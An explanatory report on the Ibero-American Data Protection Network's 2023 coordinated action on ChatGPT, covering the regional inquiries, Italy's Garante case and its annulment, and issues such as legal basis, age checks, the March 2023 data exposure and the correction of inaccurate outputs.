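# The Ibero-American Data Protection Network's 2023 coordinated action on ChatGPT

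## The network and what it agreed in May 2023

On 8 May 2023 the Ibero-American Data Protection Network announced that its members would supervise ChatGPT, the chatbot from the American company OpenAI, and coordinate their work. The network goes by its Spanish initials, RIPD (Red Iberoamericana de Protección de Datos), and brings together data protection authorities from Latin America and the Iberian peninsula. OpenAI had released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, and Italy had restricted it by the following spring.

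In data protection law, personal data means any information about a person who can be identified from it, either alone or combined with other information. A name counts, and so does a question that someone types into a chatbot from a registered account. Processing is anything an organisation does with personal data, such as collecting, storing, sharing or deleting it. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data.

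A data protection authority is the public body that enforces a country's or region's data protection law. Muñoz del Arco described the RIPD's model rules for these authorities in *Red Iberoamericana de Protección de Datos*, a 2023 presentation from the network's secretariat. Under those rules, an authority should be independent, have powers to investigate and impose sanctions, and deal with citizens' complaints, and the courts should be able to review its decisions.

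### The RIPD

The network grew out of a meeting in La Antigua, Guatemala, on 1–6 June 2003. Representatives of 14 countries attended, according to the Universitat de València, and they wanted a standing way to exchange information and experience. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD (Agencia Española de Protección de Datos), initiated the network and still runs its permanent secretariat. Later that year, the Ibero-American heads of state and government recognised the network at their summit in Santa Cruz de la Sierra, Bolivia.

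Data protection law was young in the region. Chile passed the first such law in Latin America in 1999, and Argentina followed in 2000 (Badillo and Imran, 2024, *Regulatory Strategies and Priorities of Data Protection Authorities in Latin America*). By 2023, 14 countries in the Americas had one, by Muñoz del Arco's count. The RIPD tried to influence this process through persuasion. It held meetings, published guides on subjects such as cloud computing and artificial intelligence, and in 2017 approved model standards that legislators could borrow from.

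The network has no power over companies, so it cannot fine OpenAI, order it to hand over documents or rule on a complaint. In its standards, the RIPD (2017) described itself as a permanent forum for exchanging information, open to every Ibero-American country. The Argentine law firm Marval, in *RIPD Advances Regional Data Privacy Agenda* (2026), describes the latest edition of those standards as non-binding. Any legal force behind the ChatGPT action therefore had to come from a national or regional authority acting under its own statute. The network had little to coordinate in countries without such an authority. Chile, despite its early law, still had no dedicated authority in 2024, although its consumer agency could supervise the use of personal data in consumer matters.

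The network had sixteen member authorities at the time of the action, including Colombia's Superintendence of Industry and Commerce (SIC), which enforces that country's personal data law and gave the figure in a communiqué, *Superindustria le pone la lupa a la aplicación "Chat-GPT"* (2023). They did not necessarily represent sixteen countries, because the network also admits regional bodies. In September 2023, for example, it welcomed the authorities of two Mexican states and the ombudsman of Buenos Aires. Mexico's federal authority, the INAI, held the presidency. The members had renewed its term at a meeting in Bolivia in February 2023, according to the *Memoria Anual 2023*, the annual report of Spain's authority, the AEPD.

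### From the Italian order to the announcement

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first to act. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to provisionally limit its processing of the personal data of people in Italy. Palhares and Villela (2023), in *Autoridades de proteção de dados investigam o ChatGPT*, stress that the Garante acted urgently and without a full investigation. According to Cañedo and Rodriguez Castro (2023), in *Spain initiates pre-investigative proceedings against OpenAI, owner of ChatGPT*, a data breach involving users' conversations with the chatbot was part of the background. Press reports soon spoke of a ban or a block, although the order concerned what OpenAI could do with data.

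In early April, Spain's AEPD instead asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) to put ChatGPT on the agenda of its next plenary. The EDPB brings together the EU's data protection authorities to keep their application of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, consistent. According to Telecinco's *España inicia una investigación a OpenAI, propietaria de ChatGPT* (2023), the AEPD reasoned that processing on a global scale that could significantly affect people's rights called for harmonised action at European level.

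The plenary met remotely on 13 April. The minutes, the EDPB's *78th Plenary meeting* (2023), cover ChatGPT in only a few lines, under "any other business". The Garante reported on its actions, and the members decided to launch a task force to exchange information and foster cooperation on possible enforcement against OpenAI. They let each authority choose whether to join. Spain and Portugal both attended. On the same day, the AEPD announced its own preliminary investigation, to run in parallel with the task force.

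Two weeks later, on 27 April, the RIPD's authorities met to discuss ChatGPT. The INAI, which held the network's presidency, and the AEPD, its secretariat, had called the meeting. According to the AEPD's annual report, the authorities agreed to cooperate effectively on the actions each of them took within its national powers. So the agreement dates from April, and the network made it public on 8 May.

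The AEPD's involvement in both efforts probably explains the resemblance to the European task force. It had asked for European coordination and sat in the plenary that set up the task force, and two weeks later it helped call the Ibero-American meeting. But it could not give the Ibero-American effort the legal system that backed the European task force.

### The announcement of 8 May

The details of the announcement come from the SIC's communiqué of 15 May and the trade press, not from the network's own text. The communiqué and the press reports agree on the main points.

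The network began by saying that ChatGPT "may entail" risks for users' rights in relation to their personal data, as DataGuidance's *RIPD announces coordinated action into ChatGPT* (2023) paraphrases it. Its concerns included the legal basis for the processing (the ground that makes a use of data lawful), people's ability to exercise their rights, transfers of data without consent, missing age checks and security. The network presented these as possible problems. It did not state that OpenAI had broken any law, and such a statement would have had no legal effect.

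The 16 authorities proposed "to initiate supervision" of the service and to coordinate their actions within the network "for the first time in history". *RIPD launches coordinated action against ChatGPT*, a news item from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), quotes both phrases in English. The SIC's English version gave the same two points but added that the authorities would supervise ChatGPT "within the framework of their competencies". The commitment of 8 May gave no authority a new power, so one that could only issue recommendations was still limited to them. Nor did any authority undertake to use a particular power it already had.

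The phrase "for the first time in history" applies only to coordinated enforcement. The RIPD had already coordinated other work, including its 2017 standards and its recommendations on health data during the pandemic. The AEPD called the ChatGPT effort the first coordinated investigative action within the network, and Muñoz del Arco called it the first cooperation on legal compliance.

The network advised users to read the service's privacy policy before providing personal data. The SIC, which had by then opened its own investigation, went a little further and told Colombians to consider whether to enter personal data at all, and to treat ChatGPT's answers with caution while the proceeding ran. Neither told people to stop using the service, and the advice placed no duty on OpenAI.

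Neither the SIC nor the trade press reported a timetable, a lead authority, a common procedure, a shared list of questions for OpenAI or a promise to publish a common result. Without a lead authority or a timetable, OpenAI had no single office to which it could give one answer for the region, and nobody outside the network knew when to ask what had become of the action.

### What "coordinated action" means

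A coordinated action here means that the RIPD's member authorities run separate proceedings, each under its own national law, but share information and coordinate their timing. The network also uses the term more loosely. In its annual report, the AEPD used *acción coordinada* for a plan to ask the Inter-American Court of Human Rights for an advisory opinion on data protection, which involves no company or investigation. Other descriptions suggest closer cooperation than the members agreed. DataGuidance wrote of a "coordinated investigation", and the Colombian law firm OlarteMoure, in *ChatGPT under inspection* (2023), of a "joint action" among the 16 authorities.

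Under this arrangement, one authority might write to OpenAI to ask, for example, how a user can have false information corrected. It would share what it learned with the others, as far as its own confidentiality rules allowed, and a second authority could use the reply to ask better questions in its own proceeding. Each authority would then decide for itself, and the decisions could differ because the same conduct may breach one country's law and comply with another's. Badillo and Imran note that the region's older statutes largely follow the EU's 1995 directive on data protection, while Brazil and Panama legislated after the EU had adopted the GDPR.

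The main argument for working this way is that it saves resources. Most of the authorities that Badillo and Imran studied said they were short of resources, and several, including those of Argentina, Mexico and Panama, also had to enforce transparency law with the same staff and budget. It helps these offices a good deal if an authority abroad has already obtained the technical answers. But members don't have to share anything or act at all.

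A joint investigation goes further. Several authorities run a single inquiry, gather shared evidence and usually publish joint findings, even if each keeps the power to impose its own sanction. The RIPD did not announce a joint investigation. The presentation in which Muñoz del Arco described the ChatGPT action as under way lists joint investigations, mutual assistance and common criteria among the areas where regional networks still had much to do.

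The EDPB's ChatGPT task force is a closer parallel. Like the RIPD's action, it existed to exchange information and left enforcement to the national authorities, and participation was voluntary. But its members all apply the GDPR, so if they agree on what it requires of a chatbot, they have agreed on the law that each of them must enforce. RIPD members who reach the same view of ChatGPT still have to justify it under different statutes.

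EU law also provides for binding cooperation, and the EDPB used it at its plenary of 13 April, just before turning to ChatGPT. The case concerned Facebook's transfers of personal data to the United States. The Irish authority led the case and drafted a decision because Meta, Facebook's owner, has its European company in Ireland. Several other authorities, including Spain's, objected to the draft. When the authorities could not reach a consensus, the dispute went to the EDPB under Article 65 of the GDPR, and the board had two months to settle it. The board had to decide whether the Irish decision must include a fine, an order to bring the processing into line with the law, or both. Twenty-seven of its EU members voted for the binding decision and one abstained. The Irish authority then had at most a month from notification to adopt a final decision on that basis (EDPB, 2023). It fined Meta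 €1.2 billion and ordered the company to suspend the transfers.

The RIPD has no equivalent. If the AEPD had disagreed with a draft Colombian decision on ChatGPT, it could have objected in a meeting, but the SIC would have been free to ignore the objection. The Spanish authority could put real pressure on its Irish counterpart but not on its Latin American ones, even though it runs the network's secretariat.

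### The 2021–2025 plan

The action carried out the part of the network's 2021–2025 strategic plan that dealt with investigations. As Badillo and Imran summarise it, the RIPD would identify real cases affecting citizens across the network, so that the authorities "in all or most countries" could respond from their own countries *ex officio* (on their own initiative, without waiting for a complaint). The plan also included a larger role for the network's permanent group of national authorities, which would agree common criteria on technologies such as artificial intelligence.

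Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, rarely opens cases on its own initiative. It registered 22,348 new cases in 2023 and opened 50 of them itself, including cases that followed notices of data breaches. Nearly all the rest were complaints. Relying on complaints works badly for a service like ChatGPT, because people whose details are in the training data may never find out and so have no reason to complain.

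ChatGPT fitted the plan's description well because it was a single service, run by one foreign company, with users across the region. Each authority could open a file under its existing national law, without a treaty or new powers, which helps explain how the network went from a meeting to a public announcement in eleven days. It also meant that what followed the announcement depended on how many of the sixteen authorities chose to open a file. The plan had set the threshold at "all or most countries".

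## The privacy concerns and OpenAI's answers

OpenAI has not publicly replied to any of the concerns that the RIPD announced. It did answer much the same questions from Italy's authority, the Garante. The Garante's decision, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), records the answers and imposed a fine, which OpenAI appealed. OpenAI wrote those answers with EU law in mind, and a Latin American authority would not have had to accept them.

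### The Italian demands of April 2023

On 11 April 2023 the Garante offered to suspend its restriction on ChatGPT if OpenAI took nine measures. The order, *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), set a deadline of 30 April for seven of them, which concerned the service itself. OpenAI had to publish a notice about training that also addressed people who had never used ChatGPT, and show users its privacy notice before they registered. It had to let people object to the use of their data and have false information about them corrected. It also had to change its legal basis for training on users' data and ask users their age. The other two measures were a plan for proper age verification and an information campaign in the Italian media.

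OpenAI replied on 28 April, and ChatGPT was available in Italy again the same day. The company had published a page for users and non-users on the personal data it trains on, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2023) described. It had also linked its privacy policy from the sign-up page, added an online form through which people in Europe could object or ask for deletion, and started asking for a date of birth. On 25 April it had let users turn off their chat history, which kept new conversations out of training. It offered less on correcting personal data, telling the Garante that it was still looking into the matter.

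Some of the new information also reached people outside Europe, according to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023), so Latin American users may have benefited a little from the Italian order. The RIPD was not responsible for any such benefit, since it announced its action ten days after OpenAI's letter. The Garante had set its demands more than two weeks before the network's authorities met to discuss ChatGPT.

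### Legal basis

A controller needs a legal basis for each use of personal data, and three are relevant to ChatGPT. Consent means the person has agreed to the use, knowing its purpose. Contract covers data use that is necessary to deliver a service the person has signed up for. Legitimate interest lets a controller use data without asking if it has a genuine interest, needs the data for it and has checked that the person's interests do not outweigh it.

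OpenAI gets personal data from the web and from what users type into ChatGPT. It told the Garante in November 2023 that more than 99% of the data for pre-training, the first stage of training, came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. It filtered out some sites, including those that mainly collect personal information, but said it could not exclude all personal information because the model needs it to learn how language works and to understand questions. Many of the people on those pages have never used ChatGPT. OpenAI needs what users type to answer them, and may also use it to train later models.

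The Garante found OpenAI's first explanation, from 6 April 2023, confused, because it referred to both contract and legitimate interest. It ordered the company to stop relying on contract for training and to choose between consent and legitimate interest. OpenAI chose legitimate interest and kept contract for running the service. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) still follows that division, with consent added for some advertising:

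| What OpenAI does | Legal basis it gives in Europe |
|---|---|
| Answers a user's prompt | Contract |
| Trains models on web pages | Legitimate interest |
| Trains models on users' conversations, unless they opt out | Legitimate interest |
| Shows ads based on past chats | Consent |
| Shows generic ads | Legitimate interest |

Meta, Anthropic and Mistral AI also cite legitimate interest, according to the law firm Philip Lee. In its May 2024 report, the EDPB's ChatGPT task force did not decide whether they are right to do so. It treated the collection of training data separately from users' prompts, as the law firm William Fry explains in *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*. For web data, it suggested safeguards that could help a company pass the balancing test, such as excluding public social media profiles and deleting or anonymising personal data before training.

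The Garante's main objection was the lack of evidence that OpenAI had settled on a legal basis before it started. OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but the first draft of its written assessment dated from 24 February 2023. OpenAI replied that it had launched ChatGPT as a free research preview, had not expected a major consumer service, and had not been subject to the GDPR before the launch. This may explain why it had no assessment at launch, but is a weaker excuse for the next six weeks, since OpenAI and its lawyers began work on the assessment only on 11 January. Colombian law has a comparable duty, demonstrated accountability, which requires a company to be able to prove that it has effective compliance measures in place. The SIC focused its own investigation on that duty.

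Colombia's Law 1581 of 2012 is stricter on web-scraped data than the GDPR because it requires consent by default. A controller needs the person's prior and informed authorisation and must be able to produce a record of it later. The exceptions include medical emergencies and data of a public nature, but there is no general exception for legitimate interest. OpenAI can ask for consent when a Colombian opens an account, but not when a crawler has copied a forum post that names someone, because it doesn't know who the person is or how to reach them. An objection form doesn't meet the requirement, because failing to object is not consent. Under the GDPR's legitimate-interest basis, the same form would count in OpenAI's favour as a safeguard.

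OpenAI's best argument in Colombia would probably be the exception for data of a public nature, but Colombian regulations define such data by kind, with examples such as a person's profession or the contents of a final court judgment. A health complaint on an open forum does not become public data just because anyone can read it. Argentina's law is more lenient and does not require consent for data from sources with unrestricted public access.

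Brazil, like the EU, accepts legitimate interest as a legal basis for processing personal data, but a company still has to show that it applies. Palhares (2023), in *Data Protection and Large Language Models*, reports a petition to the Brazilian authority that accused OpenAI of lacking a legal basis, among other violations.

Consent is easier to obtain for what users type, but a user can consent only for themselves. If someone pastes a colleague's medical letter into ChatGPT, the colleague has not consented to its use.

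### Information given to users

The RIPD was also concerned about the information users receive. Controllers must clearly explain what they do with people's data and why. The Garante examined the privacy policy that was online on 30 March 2023 and found several faults. OpenAI had published it only in English, and new users did not see a link to it before they entered their details. The policy covered only users, not people whose data came from the web. Users would have struggled to work out that OpenAI trained on their conversations, because the policy listed only general purposes, such as improving the services and conducting research, without matching them to types of data.

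In its defence, OpenAI pointed to more than 170 posts, research papers and other publications since 2016, several of which described its use of public web data. It also said that it had used a pop-up in ChatGPT since the launch to warn users that its trainers might review their conversations. The pop-up is the stronger argument because users saw it before they typed anything. Research papers do little to inform someone who has no reason to suspect that a language model has learned from a page about them.

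The Garante had ordered the media campaign to reach these people. OpenAI began it on 15 May 2023 with an interview in one Italian newspaper and notices in two. It had not first agreed the content with the Garante, which objected strongly.

### Data subject rights

Data subject rights allow people to see, correct or delete the data that a controller holds about them, or object to its use. Much like users of other online services, ChatGPT users can export their conversation history and delete single chats or their whole account. Under the May version of OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company removes deleted data within 30 days, except for data it keeps for security or to meet legal duties, and chats it has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the account for training.

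The default on training has hardly changed since the RIPD's announcement. OpenAI's June *Privacy policy* (2023) allowed the company to train on users' content unless they opted out. Its 2026 policies for Europe and the United States keep this arrangement in almost the same words. Opting out affects only future training and does not remove what a finished model has already learned.

People without an account have fewer options. They have to find OpenAI's form, show that the request concerns them and rely on the company to act on it. Their rights also depend on where they live. OpenAI gives Europeans a list of "statutory rights", including the right to object to processing based on legitimate interest. In its US policy, OpenAI tells people they may have certain rights "depending on where you live", but doesn't include the right to object among its examples. National law determines what Latin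 American users can demand.

### Transfers to third parties

A company that sends personal data to a contractor, such as a hosting provider, normally remains responsible for it, and the contractor may use the data only on the company's instructions. In a consent-centred system, the company, as controller, generally needs the person's permission before giving data to a third party that will use it for its own purposes. Colombian regulations call the first arrangement a transmission and use "transfer" only for data sent to another controller. The network raised only "possible" transfers of this kind, as DataGuidance reported, and named no recipient.

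OpenAI told the Garante in November 2023 that it used no personal data for profiling, advertising or sales offers. That is no longer true, as it began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* (2026). The ads appear on the free plan and on Go, a cheaper paid plan. Under its US policy, OpenAI can receive information from advertisers about what people have bought, and it shares limited information with marketing partners that do not act as its contractors. OpenAI says that in Europe advertisers receive only aggregate figures, such as views and clicks.

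ebizLatam's *OpenAI expande ChatGPT Ads a Argentina y 14 países de la región* (2026) reported on 2 November 2026 that OpenAI was expanding ChatGPT advertising to Argentina and 14 countries in the RIPD's region. In Europe, OpenAI asks for consent before using past chats to personalise ads, while its US policy offers free users settings to control what data the company uses. Neither policy was written for Latin America. Where the law requires prior consent, the European approach would be much easier to defend than a setting users have to find for themselves.

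### Age controls

Most data protection laws give children extra protection. In Colombia, a controller may process children's data only in a way that respects their best interests, and it needs authorisation from a parent or other legal representative. A website can check age by asking for a date of birth (an age gate), but this stops only children who answer truthfully. It can also estimate age from a photo or behaviour, or verify it against a document.

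OpenAI's terms set a minimum age of 13 and required parental permission for users under 18, but until the Italian order ChatGPT had no age gate, so anyone could sign up. The company argued that neither Italian law nor the GDPR required age verification, that it did not aim ChatGPT at children, and that it had trained its models to refuse harmful requests from users of any age. It described the checks it introduced after the order as voluntary. The Garante accepted that Europe had no common standard for verifying age, but rejected this as a reason for doing nothing.

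OpenAI hired Yoti to check users' ages in Italy. By November 2023, users there could prove their age with a selfie, an identity document or a credit card, and Yoti passed only the result and a session number to OpenAI. OpenAI put the selfie method's average error at 1.79 years, which is large for a check meant to tell a 12-year-old from a 13-year-old.

OpenAI's 2026 policies for Europe and the United States keep the same age limits, and the company now also estimates users' ages to adapt the service to them. Teenagers and parents can link their accounts, which lets the parent manage some settings and receive an alert if OpenAI detects a serious safety concern. Because the link is optional and can end at any time, it helps families who already agree about ChatGPT but is weak evidence of parental authorisation.

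### Security and the March 2023 exposure

A controller must protect personal data with measures that suit the risk. According to DataGuidance, the RIPD was concerned that it did not know whether ChatGPT had adequate measures. OpenAI had already admitted one failure and described it in detail in *March 20 ChatGPT outage*.

ChatGPT's servers kept some user information in a cache and reused a pool of connections to reach it. If the server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the response stayed in the connection and could be returned for the next request that used it. This usually caused an error, but sometimes the leftover data matched the type requested, and one user saw another's information. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March 2023, OpenAI made a change that greatly increased the number of cancelled requests.

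A bug let some users see the titles of other people's chats, and possibly the first message of a new conversation. It may also have exposed payment-related information of 1.2% of the paid ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. This included names, email and payment addresses, and the type, expiry date and last four digits of credit cards, but not full card numbers. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline, fixed the bug, added checks that the data matched the user requesting it, and notified those affected. It told the Garante that 440 of them were in Italy.

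OpenAI reported the incident to the Irish authority within 72 hours, the GDPR's time limit, but not to the Garante. It said it had assumed the Irish authority would pass the information on. The Garante replied that OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time and so could not deal with Ireland alone. Latin American authorities had even less information, because OpenAI's public account gave no numbers by country.

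### Accuracy

Neither DataGuidance nor OlarteMoure lists accuracy among the concerns the RIPD announced. The SIC's advice to treat ChatGPT's answers with caution was not an allegation against OpenAI. A national authority could still raise the issue of accuracy. Colombia's Law 1581, for example, requires personal data to be truthful, complete and up to date.

Suppose ChatGPT tells users that Ana Torres, a fictional lawyer in Bogotá, lost her licence in 2019. This is false, and she asks OpenAI to correct it. An ordinary database would have an entry for her that someone could change, but a language model doesn't. It produces an answer by predicting which words are likely to come next, using billions of numerical values set during training. The false statement may come from an inaccurate web page, a mix-up with another Ana Torres, or no particular source.

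OpenAI could delete a record that contains the claim, such as a web page in its training data or a stored chat. This keeps the record out of future training, but the current model has already learned from it and may still repeat the claim. If the model made the claim up, there is no record to delete.

A filter on the output works faster. It can stop ChatGPT from answering questions about Torres, which hides the false claim but also her real career, and may hide information about other lawyers with the same name. The Austrian privacy group noyb described this problem in an April 2024 complaint about a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not block the wrong date without blocking everything else about the person.

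Retraining changes the model itself. Retraining from scratch for one person would be extremely expensive, and the new model could still invent something false about her. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on selected examples, is cheaper and can make the right answer more likely, but the model may repeat the old claim when someone phrases the question differently.

OpenAI told the Garante in November 2023 that it corrects errors where it can, for example through fine-tuning, and otherwise removes the person's information from ChatGPT's answers altogether. The Garante's April order had already allowed erasure where correction was technically impossible. GRIP's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* quotes the EDPB task force as saying that OpenAI suggests users "shift from rectification to erasure" when correction is not feasible. In that case, ChatGPT would stop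 repeating the false claim about Torres but would not replace it with correct information.

On accuracy more generally, the task force acknowledged that OpenAI trains ChatGPT to build a model, not necessarily to supply correct facts. But users are likely to take its output about people as true, so the task force wanted OpenAI to warn them that the text may be "biased or made up". It found such warnings useful but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can't be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*. According to a Reuters report in ThePrint, national investigations were still open, and the task force presented its views as a "common denominator" among the authorities. They were not a finding against OpenAI in a particular case.

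OpenAI's policies still do not guarantee that it will correct false information about people. People can ask it to correct or remove such information, and both the European and US versions say it will consider the request in light of "applicable law and the technical capabilities of our models". ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Considers Correction Requests by Law* records the same clause in the version for the rest of the world, which applies to most people in the RIPD's region.

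## Which authorities acted, and their power over a foreign company

At least three data protection authorities in the RIPD's region opened files on ChatGPT in 2023: those of Spain, Colombia and Brazil. All three files began as inquiries, in which an authority collects information without accusing anyone. If the authority then suspects a breach, it sends the company a formal charge listing the provisions it may have breached, considers the reply and decides the case. Italy's Garante took OpenAI through all these stages, so its case is a useful benchmark for how far the other three got.

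| Authority | File opened | Last known stage | Published final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garante (Italy) | March 2023 | Decision, November 2024 | €15 million fine, annulled in March 2026 |
| AEPD (Spain) | April 2023 | Inquiry, still open in July 2024 | None found |
| SIC (Colombia) | May 2023 | Inquiry | None found |
| ANPD (Brazil) | By August 2023 | Inquiry | None found |

The 8 May announcement did not commit any authority to a particular step, so it is not evidence that Argentina, Mexico, Peru, Uruguay or Portugal also opened a file.

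### The three inquiries

Colombia's case has the clearest link to the network. On 15 May 2023, the SIC announced that it had opened an investigation on its own initiative, and described it as part of the RIPD's coordinated work. The SIC named one company, OpenAI OpCo, LLC, and one statute, Law 1581 of 2012. It wanted to know whether OpenAI had taken the measures required for demonstrated accountability.

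This was a practical choice for an office that could not easily inspect a language model in the United States. The SIC could ask OpenAI for its policies and risk assessments and treat missing ones as a breach, without having to work out what the model had learned about particular people. No charge, order or decision has come to light since. The case may still be open, or the SIC may have closed it without publishing anything.

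Spain's AEPD had announced its preliminary investigation on 13 April, before the network met. The best evidence of what followed comes from a dispute over access to information. In January 2024 Apedanica, an association that had sent the agency two complaints about OpenAI, asked about the status of its work on the company. The agency replied in March that the complaints had no effect because they did not meet the requirements of its official form. It said its own inquiries were still under way and that the only information it could offer was a link to its press release from the previous April.

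Apedanica appealed to Spain's transparency council, which rules on refusals to release public information. According to the Consejo de Transparencia y Buen Gobierno's *Resolución reclamación art. 24 LTAIBG* (2024), the AEPD repeated in July 2024 that the inquiries were under way, and the council accepted its answer as complete. The public had learned little more in the fifteen months since the announcement. Digital Policy Alert's *Spanish Data Protection Authority investigation into OpenAI ChatGPT's data processing practices* (2023), an entry in a database of regulation, lists the case as "under deliberation" and records no event after the opening.

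In Brazil, Luca Belli, a professor at the Fundação Getulio Vargas, published an article in May 2023 arguing that ChatGPT violated the country's data protection law, the LGPD. The article led to a petition to the National Data Protection Authority (ANPD). Besides the missing legal basis, Palhares lists inadequate information, disregard for people's rights and the failure to appoint a data protection officer, who handles requests from the public and the authority.

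In written answers that August, the ANPD (2023) said it had received a petition about a right that OpenAI had not properly respected, and a separate complaint about a data leak. It had also opened a file, citing press reports of a leak rather than the petition or the complaint. The inquiry was to establish the extent of the incident and apply Article 48 of the LGPD, which requires controllers to report security incidents that may cause significant risk or harm. The ANPD did not name the petitioner, who was probably Belli. If so, the inquiry left out most of what Belli had raised, including the legal basis for training. In October, Palhares still found no official mention of an investigation on the ANPD's website.

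By early 2025 Belli was arguing that data protection enforcement in Brazil was in its infancy and had little effect, and that the ANPD needed substantial reform. The ANPD is not known to have replied directly. A more favourable account by the law firm Jones Day, *Brazil Amps Up Enforcement of Data Protection Law* (2024), cites a series of orders and regulations from 2024 as signs that the ANPD intended to enforce the law aggressively. But the firm also doubted that the authority had the resources to find violations without a formal complaint or a lead from abroad. The ANPD had both for ChatGPT by mid-2023, so a lack of leads cannot explain its narrow inquiry, though a lack of staff might.

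On 14 May 2025, Brazil's federal prosecutors, who are separate from the ANPD, formally recommended that OpenAI warn users when an answer contains information that the model generated and did not take from a verified source, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Public Prosecutor's Office issued a formal recommendation to OpenAI* (2025). The prosecutors based the recommendation, which is neither a charge nor a finding, on people's rights under the LGPD.

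### Being covered by a law and having to obey it

A data protection law's territorial scope may cover a company that the authority has no practical way to punish. The authority's power to punish depends on whether it can deliver an order, collect a fine or stop the service.

Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD, applies to any organisation that processes the personal data of individuals in Brazil, wherever the organisation is based, according to Jones Day. OpenAI therefore doesn't need an office in Brazil to be covered.

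Colombia's rule is narrower as written. Article 2 of Law 1581 covers processing carried out on Colombian territory, and it covers controllers based abroad when international rules or treaties make Colombian law apply to them. When someone in Bogotá types a question into ChatGPT, the SIC has a good argument that OpenAI is collecting the data in Colombia. The argument is weaker when a crawler copies a page about the same person from a server in another country. The SIC did not explain in its announcement why the law applied, but it referred to users' personal information, for which the argument is stronger.

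If the SIC fined OpenAI and the company refused to pay, the authorities could try to collect from any subsidiary or bank account it had in Colombia. Otherwise they would need help from a court abroad, and courts are generally reluctant to collect another state's fines. An authority's power also depends on how large a fine it can impose. In Brazil the ANPD can fine a company up to 2% of its revenue in the country, with a ceiling of 50 million reais per violation, or about $10 million at the exchange rate Jones Day used. For a company with many free users and few paying ones in Brazil, the limit would be much lower than that ceiling.

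An authority can still have leverage over a company that has no local assets. OpenAI had no recognised establishment in the EU when the Garante restricted ChatGPT in March 2023, but it changed the service within weeks because it wanted to keep operating in Italy. The restriction worked because the Garante was prepared to interrupt the service. None of the three authorities in the RIPD's region is known to have tried to interrupt ChatGPT.

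### OpenAI's move to Ireland

Until 15 February 2024, each national authority in the EU could investigate OpenAI independently, as The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT* explains. ITPro's *OpenAI’s Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* reports that OpenAI had told its users its Irish subsidiary would be the controller for people in the European Economic Area and Switzerland from that date. The Irish authority recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's establishment in the EU on the same day. The GDPR's one-stop-shop then applied, which put the Irish authority in the lead, as in the case over Facebook's data transfers.

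Spain's AEPD could still comment on Irish drafts and object to them, but it could no longer normally decide a cross-border case alone. The same would apply to any Portuguese file. The exceptions are purely local cases, urgent provisional measures and cases that the lead authority declines. It is unclear whether the AEPD sent its own OpenAI file to Ireland. Five months after the change, it told the transparency council that its inquiries were still under way.

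A Spanish complaint against Meta shows how such a transfer works. On 6 June 2024 someone asked the AEPD to stop Meta from training AI on its users' posts, urgently if necessary. Twenty days later the agency provisionally shelved the complaint and sent it to Ireland. The Irish authority had meanwhile persuaded Meta to pause the plan, and in April 2025 it circulated a preliminary draft rejecting the complaint because the processing had never taken place. The complainant pointed out that Meta had since resumed its plans in Europe. In its *Resolución de archivo de actuaciones*, the AEPD responded by closing the first complaint and forwarding a new one to Ireland. The pause protected users for a time, but the complainant got no ruling on whether the training was lawful.

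Complaints against OpenAI now take the same route. The Austrian authority concluded in September 2024 that it did not have sole jurisdiction over noyb's complaint about ChatGPT's accuracy. By January 2025 the complaint had reached a complaint-handling unit at the Irish authority, and noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* lists it as pending.

### The Italian fine and its annulment

The Garante kept part of its case. It had sent OpenAI formal charges on 26 January 2024, three weeks before the Irish recognition, and it adopted its decision on 2 November. The decision became public on 20 December (Chiara, 2025). The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month campaign in the Italian media to tell people how to object to the use of their data for training. The Garante (2024) said it took OpenAI's cooperative attitude into account when setting the fine.

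OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. In March 2025 the Court of Rome suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision on the first ground, that the Garante no longer had the legal power to make it (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

The GDPR has no express rule for when a company gains an EU establishment in the middle of a case. The court relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, which it treated as authoritative though not binding. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless a final decision already exists. The court held that the Garante had opened its proceeding lawfully but should have handed it to Ireland in February 2024.

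The Garante based its defence on a distinction between completed and continuing breaches. It had sent the continuing ones to Ireland and kept those it considered complete before 15 February, such as the failure to report the March 2023 data breach. The court found no legal basis for this distinction. The opinion stated that the issue arose "mainly" with continuing breaches, which does not exclude completed ones. The court added that an authority would have to examine the substance of a case just to find out whether it was allowed to hear it. It also noted that other authorities, which it did not name, had passed their OpenAI files to Ireland.

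Lawyers disagree about which authority, if any, can now act on the conduct that the Garante had punished. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) takes the view that the case passes to the Irish authority, which will presumably deal with the alleged breaches. *Establish, Then Escape?*, an analysis on the European Law Blog, disputes this, arguing that a lead authority's competence comes from the company's establishment in its country and that OpenAI had no such establishment at the launch. If so, neither authority may be able to act on that conduct, because Italy has lost the power to do so and Ireland may never have had it.

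The court did not explain how Ireland could punish conduct that had ended before the Irish establishment existed, and this gap in the judgment supports the second view. But the 2019 opinion provides for pending cases to continue under the new lead authority, which gives the first view some support. The analysis calls the point unsettled and suggests that the EU's Court of Justice may have to resolve it.

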